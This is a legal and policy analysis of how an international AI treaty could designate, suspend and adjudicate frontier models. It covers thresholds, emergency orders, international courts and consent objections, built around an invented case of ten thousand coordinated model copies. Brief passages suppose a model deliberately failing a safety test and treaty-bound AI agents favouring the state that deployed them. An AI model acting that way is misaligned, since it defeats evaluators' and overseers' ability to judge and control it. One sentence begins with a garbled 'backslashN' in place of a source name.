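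When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and "scalability", the tools it can use, and how many people use it. The model in the invented case would be above the threshold. If the company had instead used a model trained with 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, the Commission could still have designated it. Under "scalability", the Commission could have considered what ten thousand copies can do together, without having to decide whether the copies are one system.

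The Commission can change the threshold through a separate process, using a delegated act, which is a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the governments in the EU Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and the change takes effect only if neither objects. By contrast, an emergency change in the draft by Scher and colleagues takes effect immediately but lapses if no one acts to keep it.

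No single government can block a designation. France, for example, could not veto the Commission's designation of a model from Mistral, a French AI company. This works partly because EU members had accepted the Commission's authority and the Court's jurisdiction decades before the Act. It also helps that designation requires the company to test its model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but does not ban anything. As with mpox, an official body can decide quickly and against opposition when the decision places a relatively small burden on the losing side. A treaty that switched systems off would need to offer companies and their home states much more protection.

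### Thirty days for the ten thousand copies

The draft on superintelligence would not handle the invented case very well. If the company trained its model after the agreement took effect, the training was illegal, as it would be under Miotti's treaty, which has the same threshold. If it trained the model earlier, it could keep running the copies. Scher and colleagues deliberately restrict training and leave existing models in use, because controls on running models would have to be more invasive. The director-general can change three things in an emergency, but none of them covers deployment. Another party could still claim that the ten thousand copies together amount to superintelligence, which Article I forbids anyone to deploy. But Article II defines AI as "a computational system", so the parties would again be arguing about what "system" means.

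The thirty-day rule would be more useful in the invented treaty, which restricts deployment. Suppose its director-general can change the annex figure of 10^26 for thirty days, and the company's home state sits on an executive council that decides by consensus.

The company starts the copies on day 1, and another party complains the same day. The home state sends its clarification on day 6, insisting that each copy is a separate system and that the model is below the threshold. On day 7 the director-general lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25. Each copy now falls under the presumption on its own, so for the moment it doesn't matter whether the group is one system. The home state has to stop the deployment or show that the model is harmless. On day 36 the order expires, the home state vetoes an extension, and the threshold returns to 10^26.

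The temporary order is most valuable because it can give experts a month of access to the system while it is off. If they tested the copies and found that the copies could design a pandemic virus, the main rule forbids the deployment whatever the annex figure is, and the evidence still counts after the veto. If the tests were inconclusive, the company switches everything back on. A treaty that gave the director-general this power without a matching right to test would mostly postpone the dispute.

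The company could also switch on day 8 to a smaller model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the director-general would have to lower the figure again for another thirty days. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not prevent a director-general from issuing one emergency order after another, including one on day 37 with the same content, which would make a temporary power permanent. Drafters should probably forbid a repeat order unless it rests on new evidence.

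The case for letting one official act alone is that stopping a harmless deployment is a much smaller mistake than allowing a dangerous one. If the director-general stops a harmless deployment, the company loses a month's business and its customers are annoyed, whereas a dangerous deployment that nobody stops may kill a million people. On those figures, even a modest probability of danger would justify a month's delay. The argument weakens as the delay gets longer or the orders more frequent, and it supports only orders that tighten the rules. The draft's thirty-day clause doesn't limit changes to tightening, though it is hard to see how a security risk would urgently require a higher threshold.

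A director-general who can halt a company's main product will come under heavy pressure. In both versions of the draft, the Executive Council appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Under the consensus rule, the company's home state probably could not force a dismissal alone, but it could block a second term. A single longer term would remove that threat. The draft also lets the director-general publish detailed information if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, and a later veto could not make the information secret again.

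It is harder to decide what happens on day 37. Under a consensus rule, the home state could end the order by itself, so the director-general could only delay the product. Under a majority rule, other governments could keep the product off the market indefinitely, possibly because they would like to sell their own. A compromise based on the rule for chemical weapons inspections would continue the order unless a large majority voted to end it, with the complaining state and the home state excluded from the vote. But chemical inspectors leave after a few days, whereas this order would remain in force. The treaty could therefore limit the extension to, for example, another sixty days, which is enough for proper tests, and require the ordinary amendment procedure after that. A leading AI power might accept ninety days of interference with one product more readily than a permanent change that it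 had voted against.

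## International courts and arbitration

Even if a home state can veto an executive council's orders, it cannot veto a court's judgment. But an international court can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and a government that expects to lose has little reason to consent.

### How a case reaches a court

*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) lists four ways in which a state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It can agree with another state to submit a particular dispute, or accept a case after the other state has filed it. It can join a treaty with a compromissory clause, which refers disputes about the treaty to the Court. Or it can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any state that has made the same declaration. Lawyers call this last option compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has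 to accept it. In the invented case, the first two ways would require the home state to consent while its company's product was at stake, so the other state would need one of the last two.

*Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice to 75. Of the 74 declarations in Penny's earlier count, 58 had at least one substantive reservation. In May 1994, two days before a controversial law on conservation measures took effect, Canada excluded disputes over such measures against vessels in part of the Atlantic. Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas the next year, and the Court held that the reservation prevented it from hearing Spain's case. Since 2023 Canada has also required six months' written notice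 of any claim, while keeping the right to change or end its declaration immediately, so it could withdraw its consent before a state that gives notice is able to sue.

Other states can also invoke a state's reservation against it. Pakistan's declaration excludes "all matters related to the national security" of Pakistan, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. If Pakistan sued over the ten thousand copies, the home state could invoke the same exclusion for its own national security.

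States can make reservations to compromissory clauses too, unless the treaty forbids it. The 1948 Genocide Convention has such a clause, but China does not accept it, and the United States requires its specific consent in each case. In 1999 the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's case against the United States over the NATO bombing because the United States had not consented. An AI treaty could prohibit reservations to its disputes clause, but some governments might then refuse to join.

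Arbitration also needs consent, but the parties can choose arbitrators with technical knowledge, keep the hearings secret and set a timetable. In the 1978 air services dispute, the arbitrators issued their award about five months after the two governments agreed to arbitrate.

### The United States, China and arms control

The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, with an exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States". In 1984 Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. When the Court decided it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part and gave notice that it was ending its declaration, and it lost the case in 1986. The People's Republic of China disowned an earlier Chinese government's declaration in 1972 and has never made its own. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has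 a declaration in force, and Penny doubts it has much compulsory effect.

Arms control treaties usually avoid compulsory jurisdiction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, states must consult each other and may refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent". The executive council can offer its help, ask the states to start a procedure of their choice and recommend a time limit. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states consult and can then complain to the Security Council. In 2022, Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine led to only the second formal consultation in the treaty's history, according to Renaudin's *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*. It ended without agreement, and the Security Council then rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.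 The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no disputes clause.

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency is an exception, and both the United States and China are members of the agency. It provides that disputes over its interpretation "shall be referred" to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails and the parties have not agreed on another method. This includes disputes over the Statute's definition of special fissionable material, but not disputes over the separate inspection agreements.

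The earlier draft treaty on superintelligence follows the chemical weapons model. The commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions encouraging parties to refer cases to the International Court of Justice "as appropriate", which would not give a complaining state a right to sue.

### Asking for an advisory opinion

An international body can sometimes obtain an advisory opinion without the consent of the states in dispute. In the right-to-strike case, the International Court of Justice restated three conditions for a request by a UN specialised agency. The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to ask, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. In 1996, the Court found that the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful failed the third condition,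 because WHO's competence to deal with the weapons' health effects did not depend on whether their use was lawful. A question about an army's AI agents could fail the same condition if it came from an AI organisation with no mandate over military systems.

The ILO's Governing Body voted 33 to 21 to send its question to the Court, according to CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank. One participant argued that the Court should refuse to answer because the employers had not consented. The Court replied that the ILO had made sustained efforts to settle the matter itself, and that only "compelling reasons" would justify a refusal. Similarly, a majority of an AI treaty's parties could ask the Court whether "system" includes coordinated copies, even if the home state objected.

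The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference and its executive council request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, subject to the UN General Assembly's authorisation. Neither has done so, even during the long dispute over the use of aerosols for law enforcement.

Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice do not bind states by themselves, but a treaty can make them binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does this by requiring the parties to accept the Court's opinion as "decisive". A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a majority obtain a binding interpretation. The clause would be less useful for classification, since the Court answers only legal questions.

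### Thirty months and seven weeks

The Governing Body asked for the strike opinion "urgently" in November 2023, but the Court took just over 30 months to give it. The participants had filed their last written comments by September 2024, but the Court did not hold a hearing until October 2025, and the judges then took another seven months. The climate opinion took about 27 months from the General Assembly's request, by the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*.

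In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, a company would release about 75 models in the 30 months the Court spent on the right-to-strike question. Such a delay would be less of a problem for interpreting an agreement's terms than for classifying particular models. A ruling that "system" includes coordinated copies would still apply to every later model, but a ruling that one particular model is dangerous would probably concern a product the company no longer sold.

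Other procedures are much faster:

| Procedure | Time from request or agreement to decision |
|---|---|
| Advisory opinion on the right to strike | 30 months |
| Law of the sea tribunal's opinion on seabed mining, 2011 | 9 months |
| Air services arbitration, 1978 | 5 months |
| Law of the sea tribunal's order to release the tanker *Saiga*, 1997 | 21 days |
| International Court of Justice's interim order in Ukraine's case against Russia, 2022 | 18 days |

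An interim order, which lawyers call provisional measures, sets out what states must do until the final judgment. The International Court of Justice can issue one only in a case between states, so a request for an advisory opinion would not stop an AI deployment. Before issuing one, the Court must find that it probably has jurisdiction, that the rights the applicant claims are plausible, and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. These orders are binding, but Russia did not obey a 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.

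The risk requirement could be a serious obstacle for a complaint about AI. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on their shared river. The Court refused because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. A million deaths would be irreparable, but judges might not conclude from 3 successes in 200 trials of a harmless task that the danger was imminent.

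In 1999, Australia and New Zealand took their objection to Japan's experimental fishing for bluefin tuna to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it ordered limits on the catch. The next year, the arbitrators who took over the case decided they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. An AI treaty could expressly let judges act under similar uncertainty, but their orders would still need a valid basis for jurisdiction.

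### Scientific evidence in court

The Court decided Argentina's case in 2010. Each government had submitted large amounts of conflicting data about pollution, and several of the scientists spoke as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court said that such people should testify as experts, but it still weighed the data itself and found that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution.

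Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented, calling the Court's handling of the science flawed. They thought the Court should have appointed its own experts, as its Statute allows. They also criticised its practice of consulting experts privately, because the parties cannot see or challenge what those experts say.

In the whaling case, the experts testified and both sides questioned them. Japan's own expert acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill, and the Court relied on this in its judgment. The judges avoided deciding what good science is by asking only whether the programme was reasonable given its aims. Judge Hisashi Owada objected that even this test required a scientific assessment the Court was not competent to make.

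Judges in the invented case could check whether the evaluators tested the whole group and gave reasons for their choices, much as the Court checked Japan's sample sizes. They would be less able to judge whether a model had deliberately failed a test. The tribunal could appoint experts to assess this and let both governments question them.

### Security exceptions and secret evidence

The home state might argue that it needs the copies for national security. Some treaties contain a self-judging exception, which lets a state judge, at least partly, its own security needs. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

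In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on goods travelling through Russia to Central Asia. Russia invoked the WTO's national security exception and argued, with support from the United States, that only Russia could decide whether the exception applied. The WTO panel rejected that argument. It reviewed for itself whether an emergency existed, and said that political or economic differences alone would not be enough. Russia could decide what was necessary, but it had to identify its security interests in good faith, and the restrictions had to have a plausible connection with them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met these conditions.

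Later panels applied similar limits. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs, because they found no emergency of the kind required.

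If an AI treaty copied the trade exception, the home state would have to show more than commercial rivalry with another AI power. But if it exempted any deployment that a party "considers necessary for national security", judges could do little more than check whether the party acted in good faith. The home state could also withhold evidence. In a 1949 case over mines off Albania, Britain refused to show the International Court of Justice its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. An AI treaty could let judges hear secret evidence in private and count a refusal to provide it against the home state.

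### Disabling a court

The UN Charter requires states to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgments in cases to which they are parties. If a state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment in 1986. China had joined a treaty that provides for compulsory arbitration, but it refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and declared the 2016 award void.

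The United States went further against the WTO Appellate Body by preventing it from hearing any cases. A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal, and three of the Appellate Body's seven judges must hear each appeal. Appointing a judge requires consensus among WTO members. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations WTO members never accepted. The United States particularly objected to rulings against "zeroing", an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties that ignores sales at higher prices. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration kept the policy.

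On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, presented the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States refused again and cited 56 examples of what it considers overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can prevent a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in February.

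The American complaint about overreach has some merit. The WTO's members could have overruled the Appellate Body by a three-fourths vote, but they never did, so the United States had few ways to change a reading it disliked. Yet the American solution also took appeals away from governments that wanted them. Some members, including China, have since agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. China's refusal of compulsory jurisdiction at the International Court of Justice therefore does not extend to every kind of dispute.

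An AI tribunal would be harder to disable if a majority of the parties elected its judges, and if judges stayed in office until their successors took office. The International Court of Justice has both protections. Majorities in the General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges, and no state has a veto. Neither rule could stop a powerful state from leaving the treaty or ignoring a judgment.

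### What judges can add

Courts have to explain their decisions in public, which few executive councils do. In the strike case, a government can read why ten judges thought "activities" includes strikes and why four disagreed, and use either side's reasons in the next dispute. If a council announced only that the ten thousand copies were "covered", a company with two hundred copies would learn little about whether its own were covered too.

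A small state also has the same right to be heard as a large one. Vanuatu and Somalia addressed the Court in the strike case on the same terms as Germany and the United Kingdom. This would help a country without an AI industry, which might have little influence over the United States or China in ordinary negotiations. Small states would still find it harder to afford lawyers and technical experts, so a treaty would need a fund to pay for them.

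Courts usually follow their earlier reasoning, even though judgments of the International Court of Justice formally bind only the states in the case. That gives developers some basis for predicting how judges will treat a new system. But an early ruling based on a poor understanding of AI could influence many later ones.

### A standing tribunal and AI agents that follow treaties

The parties could create a specialised tribunal with judges already in office when a dispute begins, and its deadlines could be short. When a state asks the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the release of a detained ship, the tribunal must schedule a hearing within 15 days and give judgment within 14 days after the hearing. It met those deadlines in the *Saiga* case, but Guinea did not release the tanker until almost three months after the judgment. The judges also had a narrower task than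 classifying an AI system, because they did not have to decide whether the ship had broken Guinean law.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a tribunal for a different purpose, to guide AI agents that states might deploy. These agents would obey instructions unless an action would violate a designated treaty, so they would constantly have to interpret that treaty. They might reach strange conclusions, favour the state that deployed them, or rely on false evidence of state practice planted online. The tribunal could give them authoritative rulings to follow, both after incidents and on hypothetical cases, and the agents could eventually extrapolate from those rulings.

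Rulings on hypothetical cases would suit scope disputes well. A tribunal could decide whether "system" includes coordinated copies before any company had money at stake in running ten thousand of them. The International Court of Justice does not decide hypothetical disputes between states, so the treaty would have to grant the tribunal this power explicitly.

The proposal also acknowledges that a tribunal might gradually depart from what the parties want until some of them withdraw. The effects of a mistaken ruling could spread much faster among AI agents than among governments, because every agent might apply it the same day. The parties would probably want a short delay before agents adopted a ruling, except in an emergency. The proposal mainly concerns agents that states deploy, so a private company's ten thousand copies of an agent would follow the tribunal only if domestic law required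 it.

### The ten thousand copies before a tribunal

Suppose the invented treaty has a standing tribunal, a compromissory clause with no reservations, and the same deadlines as cases about detained ships. As in the earlier timetable, the company starts the copies on day 1. On day 7, the director-general lowers the compute threshold for thirty days, and the other state applies to the tribunal.

The tribunal would have to begin a two-day hearing by day 22 and issue an interim order by day 37. The director-general's emergency order expires on day 36, so the company could switch the copies back on for a day. Drafters could prevent this by shortening the tribunal's deadline or keeping the emergency order in force until the judges decide on interim measures. The scientific board should have some test results by the time the judges decide. The judges could suspend the deployment if they found the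 wider reading of "system" plausible and the risk serious enough. The home state's veto on the executive council would not affect their order.

A final judgment within 120 days of the application would come on day 127. A developer working at Google DeepMind's autumn pace would have released about ten more models by then. The interim order should therefore cover any similar group of coordinated copies, whichever model the company uses. In the final judgment, the court could settle whether a group is one system and rely on the board for its success rate. It would still have to decide whether a 1.5% success rate makes the group "capable", a question lawyers are no better placed to answer than scientists.

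This is about as fast as a fair procedure could be, but the United States and China have not accepted anything like it for a major security dispute. If the home state had agreed only to optional referral, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could keep the case out of court indefinitely. A majority of the parties might then request an advisory opinion. Even if that opinion came as quickly as the one on seabed mining, it would take nine months, and no interim order would stop the copies in the meantime.

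The home state could also accept the tribunal's jurisdiction and then ignore its order. The other parties could not enforce the order directly, but they could keep the company's products out of their markets. Some would be more willing to do that with the tribunal's order than based only on their own reading of the agreement.

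## Expansion without fresh consent: the objection and the clauses that answer it

A tribunal's ruling, a conference's vote or a director-general's order can bring a system within a treaty years after a state joined it. A government that is considering an AI agreement may see this as a reason to stay out. Its sovereignty objection would run as follows:

1. A state consents to a treaty's text as it understood that text at ratification.
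2. Later interpretation can add duties.
3. Added duties need the state's new consent.
4. A state should therefore refuse even a narrow AI agreement if others can widen its scope.

### A text or a process

The objection starts from free consent, a sound principle that the preamble to the Vienna Convention describes as universally recognised. Craven recounts in *The Ends of Consent* that the Convention's drafters kept returning to it. The US Senate had the same principle in mind in 1988, when it tied the INF Treaty to the meaning officials had given it.

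But the parties may never have shared an understanding. An article on consent by the legal scholar Samantha Besson opens by quoting a description of a treaty as "a disagreement reduced to writing", because negotiators look for words that both sides can accept and neither side wanted. Everyone who ratified the figure of 10^26 understood the same number, so a state can fairly insist on it. But if the home state took "system" to mean a single model and other governments took it to mean a group of models, a later ruling would not violate a shared understanding, because there was none. Adopting the home state's reading would also bind the others to something they had not agreed to.

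Lawyers answer the claim that interpretation adds duties by saying that it only states what the words meant all along. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, largely accepts this. He defines nonconsensual lawmaking as the creation of an obligation that binds a member state which has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted it. He excludes the interpretations that judges and officials gradually add to a treaty, because they clarify the text and do not ordinarily impose anything new. But he concedes that an expansive interpretation can sometimes change a bargain fundamentally, and cites Anne van Aaken's account of states that discover they promised more than they thought. A ruling on the ten thousand copies would feel like that to the home state, because it could let them run in good faith until the ruling but not afterwards.

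Most of the disagreement is over whether added duties need new consent. The usual reply is that a state consents to a process as well as a text. Brunnée (2016), in *The Sources of International Environmental Law*, calls her account "interactional law", because it treats lawmaking as a continuing exchange among states and formal consent as only one part of that exchange. Oona Hathaway, whom Helfer quotes, puts the argument in terms of what a government knows. It can't foresee every decision, but it joined a process that it must realise will change its obligations. (Hathaway explains this argument without necessarily endorsing it.)

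Governments do have reason to expect treaties to change. Fitzmaurice (2023) explains that they created conferences of the parties to manage environmental treaties more efficiently and flexibly. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, argues that the innovations in these treaties do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. Some organisations go further, such as the International Monetary Fund, where certain amendments to the rules bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, approve them.

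Christian Tomuschat, another scholar whom Helfer quotes, calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes conferences of the parties as essentially "international legislatures", which is unlikely to reassure a government that never meant to join a legislature. Advance consent is a much better reply for some treaties than for others. A government knows fairly well what it is risking when it accepts a rule letting three-fourths of the parties settle the meaning of "system", but not when it accepts a general power to do whatever the treaty's success requires.

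Even states that genuinely consented in advance may not comply. Helfer argues that binding reluctant states solves a "participation deficit" but can worsen a "compliance deficit", because a state that dislikes a new rule will most plausibly ignore it. The severity of this risk depends on what the rule regulates. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged all UN members to stop the financing of terrorism, using rules from a treaty that only four states had ratified. Helfer thinks such rules can work because one lax country endangers the rest, so governments want to comply if others do. With pollution, each country gains by letting the others make the effort, so compliance needs outside pressure or rewards.

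AI could resemble either. A government that believes one system could kill a million people anywhere has its own reasons to stop that system. A government that mainly believes stopping would hand business to a rival may not comply, even with a treaty it has signed. Compliance with a widened AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether governments believed the experts' evidence.

The objection still doesn't mean a state should refuse to join. Outside the agreement, it would have no vote on what "system" means, and other countries' systems could still harm it. A state without an AI industry would give up little under the wider reading. The objection is strongest for the developer's home state, which could lose a valuable product and whose membership matters most.

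### What a frozen definition loses

Drafters could satisfy the objection by fixing the definitions and forbidding anyone to widen them, but the treaty's coverage can then shrink without the parties' consent. Suppose the computing needed to get the same result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model trained just under a threshold of 10^26 operations would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 when the parties signed. The treaty would no longer cover much of what they meant it to cover.

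backslashN gives an example from a proposal called Plan A. It assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods, because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computing than its designers supposed, clusters that nobody watches may soon be large enough, or may be already.

Freezing a different measure would not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A treaty with a permanent limit on loss alone would miss any dangerous abilities a model acquired through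 reinforcement learning.

Guzman (2012), in *The Case Against Consent in International Law*, argues more broadly that if every affected state must agree to every change, states can adopt only changes that leave all of them better off, and must give up others that would help most of them a great deal. This is a good argument against giving the home state a permanent veto, but a weaker one for binding it to any reading a majority likes, since a majority can also be wrong or want to damage a competitor.

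### Later decisions in American law

In the United States the objection is also constitutional. The leading case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except where the parties "decide to permit" critical uses. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in the United States. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Their decisions also set conditions, including that governments take available stocks into account.

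The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency had ignored the conditions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the parties' later decisions "are not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them.

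One reason was constitutional. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges read the statute in a way that avoided having to decide whether Congress could do this. They also found nothing in the Protocol for the decisions to interpret, because it had no detailed conditions for critical uses. Instead, the decisions "fill in treaty gaps". Judge Raymond Randolph compared them to a later agreement between parties to a fuel-saving treaty to set a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which he said nobody would think had changed American law.

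The court called the arrangement a "political commitment". Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questions that description in its full title and notes that other commentators focused mostly on the constitutional point. The description does seem too broad. The court relied partly on the fact that the parties had approved exemptions for 2006 without criticising the United States, but governments keep quiet for many reasons. The ruling also settles only what American courts can enforce, not what the United States owes the other parties.

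The legal effect of a later decision under an AI treaty would depend largely on whether it filled a gap or interpreted an unclear word. If the treaty left the parties to choose a compute threshold later, their figure would fill a gap, and an American company could ignore it until Congress or an agency acted. A decision that "system" includes coordinated copies would interpret a word already in the text. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited". He contrasted it with a 1975 case in which judges had used a later agreement among airlines to interpret an unclear term in a treaty on passengers' claims. A court might similarly use the AI conference's decision about "system" as a guide, though it would not have to follow it.

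Congress could give later decisions more effect, and the Clean Air Act contains two models. Its general definition of the Montreal Protocol includes adjustments the parties adopt later, while its provision on methyl bromide refers to the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". An AI statute that included later changes would keep up with the treaty but invite the constitutional challenge that worried the judges. Referring to the treaty as of a fixed date would be safer in court, but the statute would go out of date quickly.

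Congress could also let an American agency adopt each decision by regulation. The EPA took about nine months to turn the parties' decision of March 2004 into a final rule. At that pace, an American company could keep running its ten thousand copies for most of a year after the conference ruled against them. A senator worried about sovereignty would probably welcome the delay, but the other parties would face the risk in the meantime.

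### Clauses for a reluctant state

A drafter can offer such a government several protections. The most explicit recent one, in the Pandemic Agreement that WHO (2025) adopted, addresses a fear that voters readily understand. Article 22(2) rules out any interpretation that would let the secretariat or the director-general direct or change a party's national law or policies, or require specific actions such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

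But the clause restrains only the secretariat. Article 19 has the conference of the parties "take the decisions necessary" to promote implementation, and Article 22(1) lets it give the secretariat further functions. The agreement's scope can also change from outside, because the agreement takes the term "pandemic emergency" from the International Health Regulations. If WHO's members amend the term there, the conference must consider the change with the aim of keeping the two texts consistent. In an AI treaty, the same clause would stop a director-general from ordering a home state to suspend a dangerous system, even briefly. Nobody has yet tested the clause in practice, since the agreement cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens. They now hope to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement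 PABS Annex* (2026).

A second protection, modelled on the WTO's Article IX:2, is a rule that interpretation may not replace amendment. The WTO's version doesn't say who decides whether a proposal is an interpretation or an amendment, so drafters could let one-fourth of the parties insist on the amendment procedure. In a treaty with 120 parties that would take 30 governments, so the four objectors in the earlier example would be too few. A much lower threshold would protect them but could paralyse the conference.

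States can also reserve a period in which to opt out. Under the Pandemic Agreement, ordinary amendments bind only the parties that accept them, and only once two-thirds have done so. For scientific and technical annexes, the conference can choose a faster method, under which an annex binds every party that does not reject it within six months. This opt-out is weak because the home state of a dangerous system has the strongest reason to use it. Governments could also argue over whether a lower compute threshold is "technical", and a developer could release several new models in the six months before the change took effect.

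Under an opt-out rule, a state that does nothing acquires a duty, whereas under interim coverage, such as the thirty-day clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the duty lapses unless the parties confirm it. This protects the home state more strongly, but if that state has a veto over confirmation, it can escape the duty by withholding consent until the interim period ends.

A government can also explain how it understands a term in an interpretative declaration when it ratifies. The Pandemic Agreement allows these declarations, and the UN secretary-general must circulate them to all parties. A declaration that "system" means a single model would count as an early written objection. But a declaration must not exclude or modify the treaty's legal effect, so a state that wanted to escape a duty would need a reservation. The Pandemic Agreement permits reservations unless they are incompatible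 with its object and purpose. In a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, a reservation exempting coordinated groups might well fail that test.

A closed list, such as the Rotterdam Convention's list of named chemicals, gives more certainty about scope. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports a looser draft definition for the pathogen annex, covering any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators were still discussing a non-exhaustive list of examples and an exclusion for influenza viruses. An exclusion removes only the item it names, so unforeseen pathogens that meet the definition would still be covered.

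A scheduled review makes a closed list less rigid, but it doesn't oblige the parties to change anything. The Pandemic Agreement requires a review of its functioning every five years, and the parties to the Rotterdam Convention have repeatedly considered white asbestos over twenty years without listing it. If the whole list expired unless the parties renewed it, they would have to negotiate seriously. Under a consensus rule, though, one government could end coverage of everything on the list by blocking renewal.

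Finally, a state can leave. A party to the Pandemic Agreement may give notice of withdrawal after two years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Helfer warns that leaving a treaty is often very difficult in practice and does not excuse earlier breaches. A small country might depend on an AI treaty for access to AI chips, while a leading AI power could leave more easily and use the threat of leaving to influence every interpretation.

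The protections have quite different effects in the invented case. Suppose 116 of 120 parties adopt a binding interpretation that "system" includes coordinated copies, and the home state is one of the four that object.

| Protection | Does the decision bind the home state? | Main cost to the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| No secretariat power over national law | Yes, because the conference made the decision | They lose emergency orders |
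| No amendment by interpretation | Probably, because "system" is a general word | They may have to argue over the label |
| Six-month opt-out, extended to interpretations | No, if it objects in time | They lose coverage of the company in question |
| Coverage that lapses unless confirmed | Only until it lapses, if the home state has a veto | They get no lasting rule |
| Interpretative declaration | Yes | They cannot claim that every party agreed |
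| Closed list of covered systems | No, until the parties change the list | They lose coverage of unforeseen systems |
| Withdrawal | Yes, until the withdrawal takes effect | They may lose the home state as a party |

### Who pays while a dispute is pending

None of these clauses settles whether the copies may run while a decision is pending. The Montreal Protocol banned methyl bromide from 2005 except for uses the parties permitted. When the parties deadlocked over these exemptions in November 2003, countries whose farmers wanted the pesticide had reason to compromise before the ban took effect. The parties settled the matter at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. The example is encouraging, although it is easier to compromise over tonnes of pesticide than over whether a system may run.

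In the invented case, suppose the copies earn $20 million a day and a decision takes 120 days. If the treaty covers them in the meantime and they prove harmless, the company loses $2.4 billion. If it doesn't cover them, everyone bears the risk. Let p be the chance that the copies kill a million people during those 120 days. At $10 million per life, a little less than American regulators use, the expected loss is p × $10 trillion. The two losses are equal when p is 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,200. Above that, the world as a whole does better if the copies stay off.

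If the home state has 4% of the world's people and the deaths would be spread evenly, its share of the loss is $400 billion, while its company earns the full $2.4 billion. The state therefore gains from letting the copies run as long as p is below 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. The two governments could agree on an estimate of p between 0.024% and 0.6% and still want opposite rules.

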